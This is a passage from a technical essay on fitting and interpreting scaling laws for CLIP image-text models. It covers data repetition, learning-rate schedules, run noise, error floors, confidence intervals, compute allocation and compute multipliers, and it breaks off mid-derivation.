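The law was fitted to four subsets of about 12.8 million pairs each. The pairs had been ranked by image-caption similarity after any text in the image was masked, so that an image couldn't score well just because its caption was printed on it. The exponent was -0.18 for the best subset and -0.10 for the worst. After four passes, the best subset's exponent was closer to zero than the worst subset's on its first pass, which implies that the exponent has a half-life of five passes or less.

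If the half-life is five passes and the exponent starts at -0.18, the exponent is -0.157 on the second pass and -0.09 on the sixth. After ten passes, the error above the floor is 76% of what it was after one, whereas ten times as much fresh data would reduce it to 66%. Ten passes therefore reduce error about as much as four and a half passes' worth of fresh data, and under this formula no number of further passes would raise that figure much above five.

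The best filter depends on the length of training. On Goyal and colleagues' curves for ImageNet, the top 10% of the pool is best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They calculated these curves from the separate subsets, then trained on the mixtures to check them.

Language-model researchers had already proposed a simpler formula for repeated data. As *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes it, the second pass over n examples counts as δn fresh ones, where δ is below one, the third as δ²n, and so on. The total can never exceed n/(1-δ), as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also points out. Goyal and colleagues instead shrank the exponent because they wanted to mix pools of different quality. The simpler formula assumes a constant exponent, but in a mixture the exponent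 changes as some pools lose value faster than others.

In both formulas, error falls more and more slowly but never rises. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that the loss of language models started to rise after too many repeats. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), on a method that trains image models without captions, found that more repetition could help, make no difference or do harm. It seems to have made no difference to Cherti and colleagues' B/32 model on LAION-80M, which scored 56.5% after 163 passes and 56.4% after 425. But the longer run used larger batches, which may have hidden a small decline.

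The number of useful passes over a dataset depends on its size. In CLIP training, a repeated pair appears among different wrong answers each time, so it is not an exact repeat. A dataset of N pairs allows N² combinations of image and caption, so doubling the dataset quadruples them. From this, Goyal and colleagues derived a half-life proportional to N, and proportional growth also fitted their mixtures best. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models, but in its theory, which covers linear regression, the benefit of repetition is capped at a level that grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 12.8 million to 400 million pairs multiplies the half-life by 31 under proportional growth, while logarithmic growth would raise the cap by only about a fifth.

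Cherti and colleagues' table suggests that repeating a small dataset many times gives worse results than training on the same number of samples from a larger one. Models trained for 38 passes over LAION-80M scored between 4 and 8 points lower than models trained on as many samples from LAION-2B. After 32 passes over LAION-400M, B/16 scored about one point lower and the other two models scored no lower. This second comparison is rough, because the LAION-2B runs of that length also made between five and six passes over their data.

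The harm from repeating data may also depend on model size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the extra loss from repetition in language models depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of parameters per unique token. Repetition should then hurt large models most on small datasets. After 34 billion samples, L/14's error was 42% higher on LAION-80M than on LAION-2B, compared with 30% for both B models. There is no such pattern on LAION-400M.

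Goyal and colleagues also applied their law to Cherti and colleagues' models and report accurate predictions for two architectures at all three dataset sizes and run lengths. They criticise the original curve for fitting runs on small datasets badly, which is a little unfair because that curve was meant to describe only the lowest-error runs. Their own law also has limits, since all their training runs used batches of 4,096 pairs and they don't know whether the fitted values would hold for a pool 100 times as large.

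Drawing a new random subset of the data for each pass is an easy way to reduce repetition. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a ViT-B/16 trained on one fixed random subset scored 64.5% on ImageNet, while a model trained on a new random subset for each pass scored 66.2% with the same number of samples.

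### Learning-rate schedules

CLIP developers usually raise the learning rate from zero during a short warmup and then lower it along half a cosine wave, so that it approaches zero at the planned end of the run. The small steps near the end let the weights settle, and much of the fall in error happens then. Stopping a 34-billion-sample run at 13 billion samples doesn't give the same result as a run planned for 13 billion, because the learning rate is still high. With a cosine schedule, you therefore need a separate training run for each length, and both studies trained separate runs for their main curves.

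A training run with a constant learning rate has no planned end, so researchers can save the model at many points and use each saved version as a measurement. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore needed only one such run per model size, which they estimate reduced the compute by 98%.

The reported GPU-hour totals show a smaller saving than 98%. On DataComp, the cosine runs took 1.03 million A100 hours and the constant-rate runs took 372,000, which is 64% less. On Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION-2B, the saving was 88%. Including the cosine runs' H100 hours raises each figure by about a percentage point. With one run at each of eleven lengths, the saving should be 45%, because the cosine runs process 5.5 billion samples per model and the one long constant-rate run processes 3.07 billion. The recorded savings are probably larger because the cosine totals include runs for tuning the settings.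 The 98% figure may refer to replacing about 100 cosine runs of evenly spaced lengths with one constant-rate run, which would save that much.

Constant-rate runs also give lower-quality measurements, because the learning rate never falls and the weights never settle. Nezhurina and colleagues call the schedule suboptimal. In their formula, which includes an error floor, switching from the cosine schedule to a constant rate moved the ImageNet exponents a lot and in opposite directions, CLIP's from -0.227 to -0.168 and MaMMUT's from -0.233 to -0.379. Still, the two methods' curves crossed between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs with either schedule. Constant-rate runs seem good enough to find out which method does better at scale, but I wouldn't use them to predict the error of a large model.

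A compromise is to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and, wherever a measurement is needed, branch off a short cooldown in which the rate falls to zero. The measurements share the constant-rate part of the run, so only the cooldowns need extra compute. Nezhurina and colleagues' runs of this kind took 44% fewer A100 hours than cosine runs on DataComp and 56% fewer on Re-LAION. *LAION-Audio-XL* uses two such runs for each model size.

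### Batch size, tuning and stability

Large batches let many GPUs work at once, but they leave fewer updates for a given number of samples. This hardly matters in a run of 34 billion samples, but in a run of 1.28 million, a batch of 32,768 allows only 39 updates, far too few to train a model. Nezhurina and colleagues used a batch of 512 for that run, which gives 2,500 updates, and increased it to about 91,000 for the longest runs. They also searched for a good batch size, learning rate and warmup for each run. Without this search, the small runs would have done worse than they should, and the curve of error against compute would have been too steep.

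Poor tuning of the large runs makes the slope too shallow, and it is harder to avoid because each attempt takes so much compute. Cherti and colleagues tuned only a few settings, mostly in the early stages of training, and otherwise relied on earlier work. A wide range of compute reduces this effect. If the largest run's error is 5% too high and the smallest run's is right, the slope between them is too shallow by 0.009 over a 290-fold range, but only by 0.004 over a 160,000-fold range.

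Cherti and colleagues had mixed batch sizes for practical reasons, since they wanted to reuse finished runs, so they checked what difference it made. They trained three models on 13 billion samples from LAION-400M with smaller and larger batches:

| Model | Smaller batch | Larger batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 62.9% | 63.37% | 0.5 points |
| B/16 | 67.34% | 67.86% | 0.5 points |
| L/14 | 72.8% | 72.98% | 0.2 points |

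The smaller batches held 32,000 to 38,000 pairs and the larger ones 64,000 to 86,000. Some of the larger-batch runs also had a retuned learning rate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. But the combined effect of these changes is small compared with the gaps of 4.4 to 5.5 points between neighbouring model sizes in the same table.

Numerical instability was a bigger problem. About halfway through training, the loss of the L/14, H/14 and g/14 models began to jump or turned into invalid numbers, and accuracy suffered. Lowering the learning rate, clipping large updates and adding normalization layers didn't help, but switching from float16 to bfloat16 did. Both number formats use 16 bits, but bfloat16 gives more of them to the exponent, so it covers a much wider range with fewer significant digits. Large models tend to produce larger internal values, which probably overflowed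 float16. If Cherti and colleagues had kept the damaged runs, the errors would have been too high only at the top of the compute range, and the scaling law would have looked shallower. Nezhurina and colleagues used bfloat16 with clipping from the start.

### How much identical runs differ

Two runs with the same settings don't give exactly the same accuracy, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Cherti and colleagues trained B/32 twice on 13 billion samples from LAION-400M and got 63.28% and 63.67%. They describe this as a variance of around 0.1%, but the gap is 0.39 points. They may have meant the statistical variance, which is 0.08 for these two numbers (a standard deviation of 0.28 points).

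Identical runs differ enough to make some of the other controls hard to interpret. The half-point effect of batch size on B/32 is barely larger than that difference, although the larger batch did better in all three models. Another control compared LAION-400M with a random 400-million subset of LAION-2B, to check that the datasets differ only in size. The results were 63.37% and 63.56%, a difference well within the noise. So was the difference in a test that drew samples at random instead of going through the whole dataset in order.

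Noise of this size has little effect on the exponent fitted across the whole range. Shifting the accuracy by 0.4 points at the H/14 end, where the error is 0.220, changes the slope across Cherti and colleagues' range by about 0.003. The effect is much larger between neighbouring runs. If two runs with errors near 0.22 differ twofold in compute, an exponent of -0.11 implies a difference of 1.6 points, and a shift of 0.4 points in one of them would move the measured slope to about -0.08 or -0.14. Two runs of one small model also provide little evidence about noise in general, and neither study repeated a large run.

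## Selecting the best runs and fitting the curve

Each finished run gives one point on a plot of test error against compute. Most points lie above the curve that a scaling law should describe, because the model was the wrong size for its compute or the dataset was too small. To remove these runs, Cherti and colleagues divided the compute axis into bins, kept the run with the lowest error in each, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of compute and error.

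### A fit by hand

Anyone can repeat the fit using two of the paper's tables, one with the ImageNet accuracies and one with the operations per image-text pair. The paper doesn't give the number of bins. The bins below, chosen for this example, are each half a power of ten wide and together hold all 29 runs.

| Compute range (GMAC) | Runs | Run with the lowest error | Its compute | Its error | Error on the fitted line |
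|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁰ to 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 | B/32, 3 billion samples | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.426 | 0.427 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁰ to 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 6 | B/32, 13 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.368 | 0.361 |
| 1.0 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 9 | L/14, 3 billion | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| 3.2 × 10¹¹ to 1.0 × 10¹² | 3 | B/16, 34 billion | 7.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| 1.0 × 10¹² to 3.2 × 10¹² | 6 | L/14, 34 billion | 3.0 × 10¹² | 0.248 | 0.244 |
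| 3.2 × 10¹² to 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2 | H/14, 34 billion | 6.5 × 10¹² | 0.220 | 0.224 |

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute and y that of its error. Over the six selected runs, x averages 11.65 and y averages -0.518. The least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible, has the slope

b = Σ(x - x̄)(y - ȳ) / Σ(x - x̄)² = -0.485 / 4.266 = -0.1137

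The line passes through the two averages, so log a = -0.518 + 0.1137 × 11.65 = 0.806, and a is about 6.4. The published exponent is -0.11, and the published value of a is 5.86. The two end points alone give an exponent of -0.116. The fit uses logarithms, so a run that misses the line by 5% counts the same whether its error is 0.43 or 0.22.

The usual regression formula gives a 95% interval of about -0.133 to -0.095 for the slope. Halving the error takes 190 times the compute at the steeper end of that interval and 1,500 times at the shallower end. Cherti and colleagues report their exponent without an interval.

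Six points are too few to show whether the relation is a straight line. Splitting the range at the L/14 run gives a slope of -0.133 below it and -0.103 above it, which suggests a curve that flattens as compute grows. But splitting at the next selected run, B/16, gives -0.104 below and -0.135 above, which suggests a curve that steepens. The L/14 run did unusually well for its compute and the B/16 run did rather badly, and either one can make the relation look curved.

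### How the selection affects the line

Fitting all 29 runs, rather than only the best, gives a slope of -0.105 and a line about 8% higher in the middle of the range. Most of that difference comes from the models trained on LAION-80M, which had too little data.

Binning has its own flaw, because it compares runs that used different amounts of compute. In the fifth bin, L/14 with 34 billion samples has lower error than L/14 with 13 billion, but it used 2.6 times as much compute. Wider bins make this worse. When each bin spans a factor of ten in compute, only three runs are selected and the slope is -0.122.

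A stricter rule keeps a run only if no other run had a lower error with the same compute or less. The runs that pass form the compute frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. Ten of Cherti and colleagues' runs pass, and the slope through them is -0.115, so their exponent is about the same with this rule as with reasonably narrow bins.

Nezhurina and colleagues report using 1,500 logarithmically spaced bins, a number they took from a study of language models. If these bins cover just the range of their runs, each is less than 1% wide, so most runs are alone in their bin and binning removes almost nothing. Most of the selection comes from keeping only the lowest errors, which left 25 CLIP runs on DataComp. They may not have applied this rule strictly, because the list includes two S/16 runs of the same length with different learning rates, and only one can have the lowest error unless they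 tied.

Keeping the lowest error also favours lucky runs. After 3 billion samples, L/14 had an error of 0.307 when trained on LAION-400M and 0.311 on LAION-2B, and the fit uses the lower figure. That gap is as large as the one between Cherti and colleagues' two identical B/32 runs, so it could easily be chance. If noise is as large as those two runs suggest, the lowest error from two equally good runs is on average 0.16 percentage points too low, and the lowest from nine is 0.4 points too low. A grid with many competing runs in the middle and few at the ends will therefore pull the middle of the curve down slightly.

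### A curve with an error floor

Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve that levels off at both ends:

L = A · (C + B)^(-α) + E

Here L is the test error and C is compute in GFLOPs. E, which stood for test error in the simpler law, is now the error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The term with A and α is a power law that shrinks as compute grows. B keeps the error from rising above 100% at very low compute, where a model can only guess.

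For CLIP trained on DataComp, they give these parameters:

| Test | A | B, as printed | α | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 57.862 | 18.391 | 0.227 | 0.111 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | 53.913 | 18.413 | 0.230 | 0.216 |

Anyone who wants to use these numbers has to correct for two quirks of the printed table. It shows α with a minus sign, although the formula already contains one. And B appears to be a natural logarithm. If B were really 18.391 GFLOPs, the ImageNet error at zero compute would be

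57.862 × 18.391^(-0.227) + 0.111 = 30

or 3,000%. If 18.391 is the natural logarithm of B, then B is e^18.391, about 9.7 × 10⁷ GFLOPs, and the error at zero compute is

57.862 × e^(-0.227 × 18.391) + 0.111 = 1.00

A model that guesses among 1,000 classes has an error of 0.999. The retrieval parameters also give a plausible error for an untrained model, 1.00. A base-10 logarithm would give an error of about 0.115, which is impossible for an untrained model.

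With B read this way, the ImageNet curve gives the following errors:

| Compute (GFLOPs) | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.758 | 0.869 |
| 10⁹ | 0.513 | 0.624 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.310 | 0.421 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.184 | 0.295 |
| 10¹² | 0.109 | 0.220 |
| 10¹³ | 0.065 | 0.176 |

B matters only for the small runs. The smallest run in the grid, S/32 on 1.28 million samples, used 7 × 10⁶ GFLOPs. The full formula gives it an error of 0.987, but without B the figure would be 1.72. By 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, B adds only 1% to the compute. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 41% of the error above the floor. The total error falls more slowly, so the exponent of 0.227 can't be compared directly with Cherti and colleagues' 0.11, which comes from a fit without a floor.

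The floor is the hardest of the four parameters to estimate, because no run comes close to it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent. If the CLIP curve's floor were 0.05 instead of 0.111, and the curve still passed through the same errors at 10¹⁰ and 10¹² GFLOPs, the exponent would drop from 0.227 to 0.169. The two curves would differ by only 0.6 percentage points at 10¹¹ GFLOPs, which is not much more than the difference between identical runs. They would differ by 1.1 points at 10¹³ GFLOPs and 2.1 points at 10¹⁴.

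The same trade-off probably explains an odd result in Nezhurina and colleagues' constant-rate runs. Switching to a constant learning rate lowered CLIP's fitted error floor on MS-COCO from 0.216 to 0.089 and the fitted exponent from 0.230 to 0.123. A constant rate makes the models worse, so a real drop of more than half in the best achievable error would be surprising.

Averaging over many tests can hide a floor. *LAION-Audio-XL* uses the same formula for the average error on 30 audio tasks and reports an exponent of 0.0574 and a 3.9% reduction in error per doubling of compute. Since 2^(-0.0574) is 0.961, these figures agree only if the fitted floor is close to zero or the 3.9% ignores the floor. In separate fits for each domain, the error on sound tasks stopped falling at about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, while the errors on speech and music tasks kept falling up to the largest run.

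### Testing the two forms on held-out runs

A formula with more parameters will nearly always fit the existing points better. To find out whether the floor also improves predictions, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted curves to the runs below a compute limit and predicted the accuracy of larger ones. They did this with a limit of 2.5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs and again with 5 × 10¹¹, which let more runs into the fit. The version without a floor drops E but keeps B. These are the results for CLIP on ImageNet, where all three held-out models had processed 3.07 billion samples:

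| Model | Measured | With floor, lower limit | Without floor, lower limit | With floor, higher limit | Without floor, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/16 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | in the fit | in the fit |
| L/14 | 76.6% | 75.3% | 77.8% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| H/14 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Root-mean-square error | | 0.0126 | 0.0155 | 0.0059 | 0.0172 |

With more points in the fit, the curve with a floor has about a third of the prediction error of the curve without one (0.0059 versus 0.0172). For MaMMUT, the errors are 0.0076 and 0.0226.

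The individual errors are better evidence for a floor than the averages. Without a floor, every prediction is too optimistic, and the error grows with distance from the fitted runs, from 0.8 points for L/16 to 2.2 points for H/14. Adding fitting points barely helps this curve. Its average error seems to rise, but only because L/16, the easiest model to predict, is now used for fitting and drops out of the average. A curve of the right shape should improve with more data, and the curve with a floor does. Its error on L/14 and H/14 alone halves, from 0.012 to 0.006.

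All of its predictions for CLIP are still too pessimistic, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The smaller runs seem to put the floor too high, or the curve is still not quite the right shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether the misses all fall on one side, because random noise would scatter the points on both sides of the curve.

The test is also small. With the higher limit, it uses two CLIP models, and the larger used only 2.3 times as much compute as the limit. *LAION-Audio-XL* reports a longer extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve only to runs below 10¹¹ GFLOPs and accurately predicted the five frontier runs above that limit, the largest of which used about ten times as much compute as the limit.

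### Confidence intervals

Nezhurina and colleagues give each prediction a 95% confidence interval, which they calculate from the uncertainty of the fitted parameters. The variance of a prediction is

σ² = Jᵀ · Cov · J

where J lists how much the predicted error changes when each parameter changes slightly. Cov, the covariance matrix, describes how uncertain each parameter is and how the uncertainties are linked. The interval extends t·σ to either side of the prediction, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2.1 for four parameters and 25 runs.

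The uncertainties in α and A need to be considered together, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Raising α by 0.01 lowers the error above the floor by 24% at 10¹² GFLOPs, but also raising A by 32% cancels that drop and nearly cancels the one at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. The data can therefore determine the height of the curve quite well while leaving α and A individually uncertain.

In the held-out tests, these intervals were too narrow. Across both models and both compute limits, the measured accuracy fell outside the interval in five of the ten predictions made with a floor, and in all ten made without one. Nezhurina and colleagues write that the CLIP measurements fell within the intervals. This is true of the fit with more points, although L/14 is exactly on the upper limit. In the fit with fewer points, L/16 and L/14 both had accuracies above their intervals.

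Part of the problem is that the formula gives only the uncertainty of the curve, and a single run also scatters around the curve. An interval for a new run would need an extra term for that scatter. With noise of 0.28 points per run, the term would widen the interval for L/14 in the last fit from about ±0.75 to ±0.95 points.

The formula also assumes that predictions are nearly linear in the parameters, which is doubtful when a change in the floor can be offset by a change in the exponent. *LAION-Audio-XL* uses a bootstrap instead, which doesn't need that assumption. The bootstrap draws a random set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting curves. If one run strongly influences the fit, the curves from draws that leave it out will look different and the interval will widen.

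A bootstrap treats the runs as independent, but many of the audio runs are not. The points for one model size come from two runs, one short and one long, with a separate cooldown for each measurement, so an unlucky start would affect a whole series of points. This probably also makes the interval too narrow.

### What the intervals leave out

Both kinds of interval assume that the formula is correct. Leaving out the floor reduced the number of parameters, which made the interval for H/14 narrower but the prediction worse. The interval was 80.2% to 81.1%, less than half as wide as the one with a floor, and its lower end was almost two points above the measured 78.4%.

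They also take the selected runs as given. Refitting the same points won't reveal whether the lowest-error runs were partly lucky, whether the grid lacked the best model size, or whether the large runs had poorer settings than the small ones. A bootstrap could cover some of this by resampling the whole grid and reselecting the frontier each time, but it can't add models that nobody trained.

A further problem is that a fitting program may not find the best curve. Taking logarithms turns a plain power law into a straight line, which has a single best solution. With a floor this no longer works, and the program has to search for the parameters from some starting guess. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined the standard method for language models, which starts the search from a grid of guesses and keeps the best result. They applied it to four published sets of runs, using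 a law with five parameters:

L = E + A₁/N^α₁ + A₂/D^α₂

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number, the fitting loss (the measure of misfit that the search minimizes) was 2% to 180% above its true minimum.

They then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one the method had returned. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Better optimization narrows this range but doesn't always eliminate it. On artificial data, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

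Their remedy is an algorithm that divides the space of possible parameters into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error of the curves in each box. It discards boxes that can't contain a good fit and splits the others into smaller ones. The remaining boxes contain every near-optimal curve, so the algorithm can report the full range of their predictions. The CLIP studies extrapolate much less far than 300-fold, so the ambiguity should be smaller. But Nezhurina and colleagues' formula also has a floor, and the range of near-optimal curves would be more informative than an interval around one of them.

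Readers often can't check how a paper selected its runs or fitted its curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, including the one by Cherti and colleagues. Of these, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Among papers that reported how many data points they used for each law, most used fewer than 50. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law can be trusted.

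The best-known case in the survey is a dispute over how to divide a language model's training compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow faster than the amount of data, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded that the two should grow about equally. Later work, led by one of Nezhurina's co-authors on the CLIP study, traced the disagreement to learning-rate warmup and decay, how each group counted parameters, and other training settings. Another group tried to repeat Hoffmann and colleagues' curve fit and could not recover the published law.

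### Splitting compute between model size and samples

The frontier also shows which model size and number of samples did best at each level of compute, and a second power law can describe how both grow with compute. Li and colleagues call this approach ratio optimization. It needs few parameters, but it doesn't predict the error.

The alternative is to fit the error as a function of model size and data, as in the five-parameter law above, and work out the best split from that. If compute is proportional to N × D, then at the best split

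α₁ · A₁/N^α₁ = α₂ · A₂/D^α₂

so a 1% increase in model size lowers the error by as much as a 1% increase in data. It follows that the best N grows as C^(α₂/(α₁+α₂)) and the best D as C^(α₁/(α₁+α₂)). If the exponents are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

Nezhurina and colleagues used the direct approach and fitted D_opt = D₀ · C^a to the frontier, where D_opt is the best number of samples seen. At 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs, their estimate for CLIP on DataComp is 23 billion samples, with a 95% interval of 19 to 27.5 billion. That is 93 GFLOPs per image-text pair, between L/32 (44) and L/16 (132). They suggest a model with 279 million parameters and a reduced text encoder. At 2.59 × 10¹² GFLOPs, the estimate is 26.4 billion samples. The two estimates imply an exponent a of about 0.72, so the best run with ten times the compute would use 5.3 times as many samples and 1.9 times as many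 operations per pair.

Cherti and colleagues' runs provide a rough check on the formula. Three of them used close to 5.2 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, for which the formula gives an optimum of about 8 billion samples. The two better runs used 3 billion samples (L/14) and 13 billion (B/16), on either side of that optimum. The worst run, B/32, used 34 billion, which is further from it. These runs used a different dataset, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

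The figure of 23 billion samples is a long extrapolation. The longest run in the fit had 3.07 billion samples, and the formula gives a higher number than that for any compute budget above about 1.3 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The formula also assumes fresh data, but 23 billion samples would take 16 passes over the 1.4 billion pairs in the dataset. Missing the optimum may not reduce accuracy much, though. L/14 would process about 12.7 billion samples with the same compute, and its predicted accuracy is 79.6%, compared with 79.4% for the supposedly optimal model. The two predictions come from different fits, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

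*LAION-Audio-XL* shows how the limits of a grid distort such an estimate. Its five models have between 27 and 340 million parameters and saw at most 1.02 billion samples. The best model size grew as C^0.405 and the best number of samples as C^0.583, but only three of the eight budgets had an optimum inside the grid. The best run used the smallest model at the three lowest budgets and the maximum run length at the two highest, so the best model size may be overestimated at both ends. An overestimate at the low end lowers the fitted exponent for model size, and one at the high end raises it. The researchers argue that the two errors partly cancel, and they call their figures indicative rather than definitive.

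CLIP's grid has the same two limits, so its exponent of 0.72 should be treated with the same caution. Both studies still find that the number of samples should grow faster than model size, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly equal growth for language models.

### What theory derives about the split

*Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) derives the best split mathematically for a much simplified form of contrastive learning. Each training pair consists of two vectors that share a hidden signal but have independent noise, as an image and its caption might describe the same scene with different irrelevant details. The model uses only the first M dimensions of each vector. It scores a pair as xᵀAy, where x and y are the shortened vectors and A is an M × M table of learned weights. The score is called "bilinear"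 because it is linear in each vector separately. Every training step uses all N pairs.

The error above the minimum has three main parts:

- The model loses information by keeping only M dimensions. This part shrinks as M^(-q), where q is larger if the signal is concentrated in the first few dimensions.
- Training stops before the model has learned the weaker directions in the data. This part shrinks as T^(-q/2b), where T is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate and b describes how quickly the noise fades in later dimensions.
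- The model learns accidental patterns in its N pairs. This part shrinks as N grows but increases with training time.

Contrastive learning differs from ordinary regression in the third part. A regression model learns one direction at a time, but a contrastive model learns how directions in one vector relate to directions in the other. If training has gone on long enough for a regression model to learn 10 directions, a contrastive model will have learned roughly the 27 pairs of directions whose ranks multiply to 10 or less, and it can fit noise in each pair.

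Compute in this model is proportional to L · N · M², where L is the number of steps. For signals that are not too concentrated (q below 2b - 1), Chen and colleagues find that the best allocation is

L ∝ C^(2b/(4b+3)), N ∝ C^((2b+1)/(4b+3)), M ∝ C^(1/(4b+3))

up to logarithmic factors. With b = 2, steps grow as C^0.36, pairs as C^0.45 and dimensions as C^0.09. If q is larger than 2b - 1, noise becomes the bottleneck and a larger share should go to new pairs. They also work out a third case, which holds M high enough that the model never runs out of dimensions to learn. It is less efficient, and the error falls more slowly with compute.

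To compare this with the CLIP estimate, one can treat L × N as samples seen and M² as operations per pair. With b = 2, samples seen grow as C^0.82 and operations per pair as C^0.18. The theory requires b > 1, so in both efficient cases the exponent for samples seen must exceed 5/7 (about 0.71). CLIP's 0.72 is just above that limit, but the audio study's 0.583 is well below it.

I wouldn't read much into the near match for CLIP. In the theory, more training means more passes over the same pairs, while Nezhurina and colleagues' models saw most pairs only once or twice. Chen and colleagues also call their model idealized and say it isn't a quantitative account of CLIP. It has no neural encoders, applies the same linear map to both vectors, and replaces the wrong captions in a batch with an average over all possible ones.

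The experiments used artificial data built to satisfy the derivation's assumptions. The measured slopes were close to the predicted ones (-2.01 against -2.00 for the number of dimensions, and -0.86 against -0.91 for training time), which supports the derivation in that setting. As training continued on a fixed set of pairs, the error fell and then rose as the model began to fit the noise.

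## How to compare two fitted curves

When one dataset or training method gives lower error than another, it may save the same fraction of compute at every scale, or its advantage may grow, shrink or reverse as compute increases. If error follows a pure power law in compute, E = a · C^b, the curves differ only in the prefactor a in the first case, and in the exponent b in the others.

### Constant and growing savings

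Suppose a baseline method follows E = a₁ · C^b₁ and a new method follows E = a₂ · C^b₂. The compute multiplier M is the compute the baseline needs to reach some error, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same error. If both have the exponent b, setting the two errors equal gives

M = (a₂/a₁)^(1/b)

Compute has dropped out of the formula, so the saving is the same at every scale. If the exponent is -0.11 and the new method cuts the error by 5%, then

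M = 0.95^(1/-0.11) = 0.95^(-9.09) = 1.59

The 5% cut in error is equivalent to using about 1.6 times the compute. On ImageNet, it would lower an error of 0.220 to 0.209. The same relative cut would take 2.8 times the compute at an exponent of -0.05, but only 1.4 times at -0.16. Converting error to compute also magnifies noise, so the gap between Cherti and colleagues' two identical ViT-B/32 runs would look like a 10% difference in compute.

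Papers express these savings differently. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compare optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. They describe a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40% saving, although the better optimizer uses 29% less compute than the baseline.

If the exponents differ, the curves cross at

C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₁ - b₂))

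and the multiplier changes with scale:

M = (C₂/C*)^(b₂/b₁ - 1)

where C₂ is the new method's compute. Take exponents of -0.11 for the baseline and -0.12 for the new method, with a crossing at 10¹¹ GFLOPs. At 10⁹ GFLOPs the multiplier is 0.66, so the new method is worse. At 10¹³ it is 1.52, and the new method's error is 4.5% lower than the baseline's.

A crossing point is hard to locate when the slopes are similar. In this example, raising one curve by 1% moves the crossing by a factor of 2.7. If the exponents differed by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the same shift would move it by a factor of only 1.2.

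When the multiplier is plotted against compute, the line is flat if the improvement is in the prefactor and rises if it is in the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) plotted this for changes to language model design in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Making the network deeper gave a multiplier of about 1.08 at every scale. Normalizing the signal between groups of layers and adding back an earlier layer's output gave 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.25 at 10²⁰. That rise corresponds to an exponent only about 2.4% larger in magnitude, which for a CLIP curve would be the difference between -0.110 and -0.113.

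When the exponents differ more, a single multiplier is almost meaningless unless the scale is given too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. After subtracting an error floor, they found exponents of -0.093 for transformers and -0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold at 2.5.

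Diffusion language models provide an example of a constant gap. Ordinary language models write text one token at a time from left to right, while masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens, several at once. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found similar slopes for both, but masked diffusion needed about 14 times the compute to match the ordinary model's loss (16 times before they changed the training loss). Two other kinds of diffusion model needed 23 and 32 times. These two estimates rely on extending the fitted lines, because the largest of the five compute budgets was only 17 times the smallest. A model that needs 23 times the compute would not, even at the largest budget, match the loss of an ordinary model trained at the smallest.

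Researchers disagree about how often a new method changes the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that data and architecture mainly change the coefficients. The rising multipliers reported by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues are evidence against this, but the changes in exponent are small. So if two similar methods have very different exponents, that is a reason to check the experiment first.

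### Curves with an error floor

The exponent means something different when the curve has a floor. Nezhurina and colleagues' formula is

L = A · (C + B)^(-α) + E

where L is the test error and E is the floor. Its derivative, the change in error for each additional GFLOP, is

dL/dC = -α · (L - E) / (C + B)

The slope on logarithmic axes is the percentage change in error for a 1% increase in compute. To get it, multiply the derivative by C/L:

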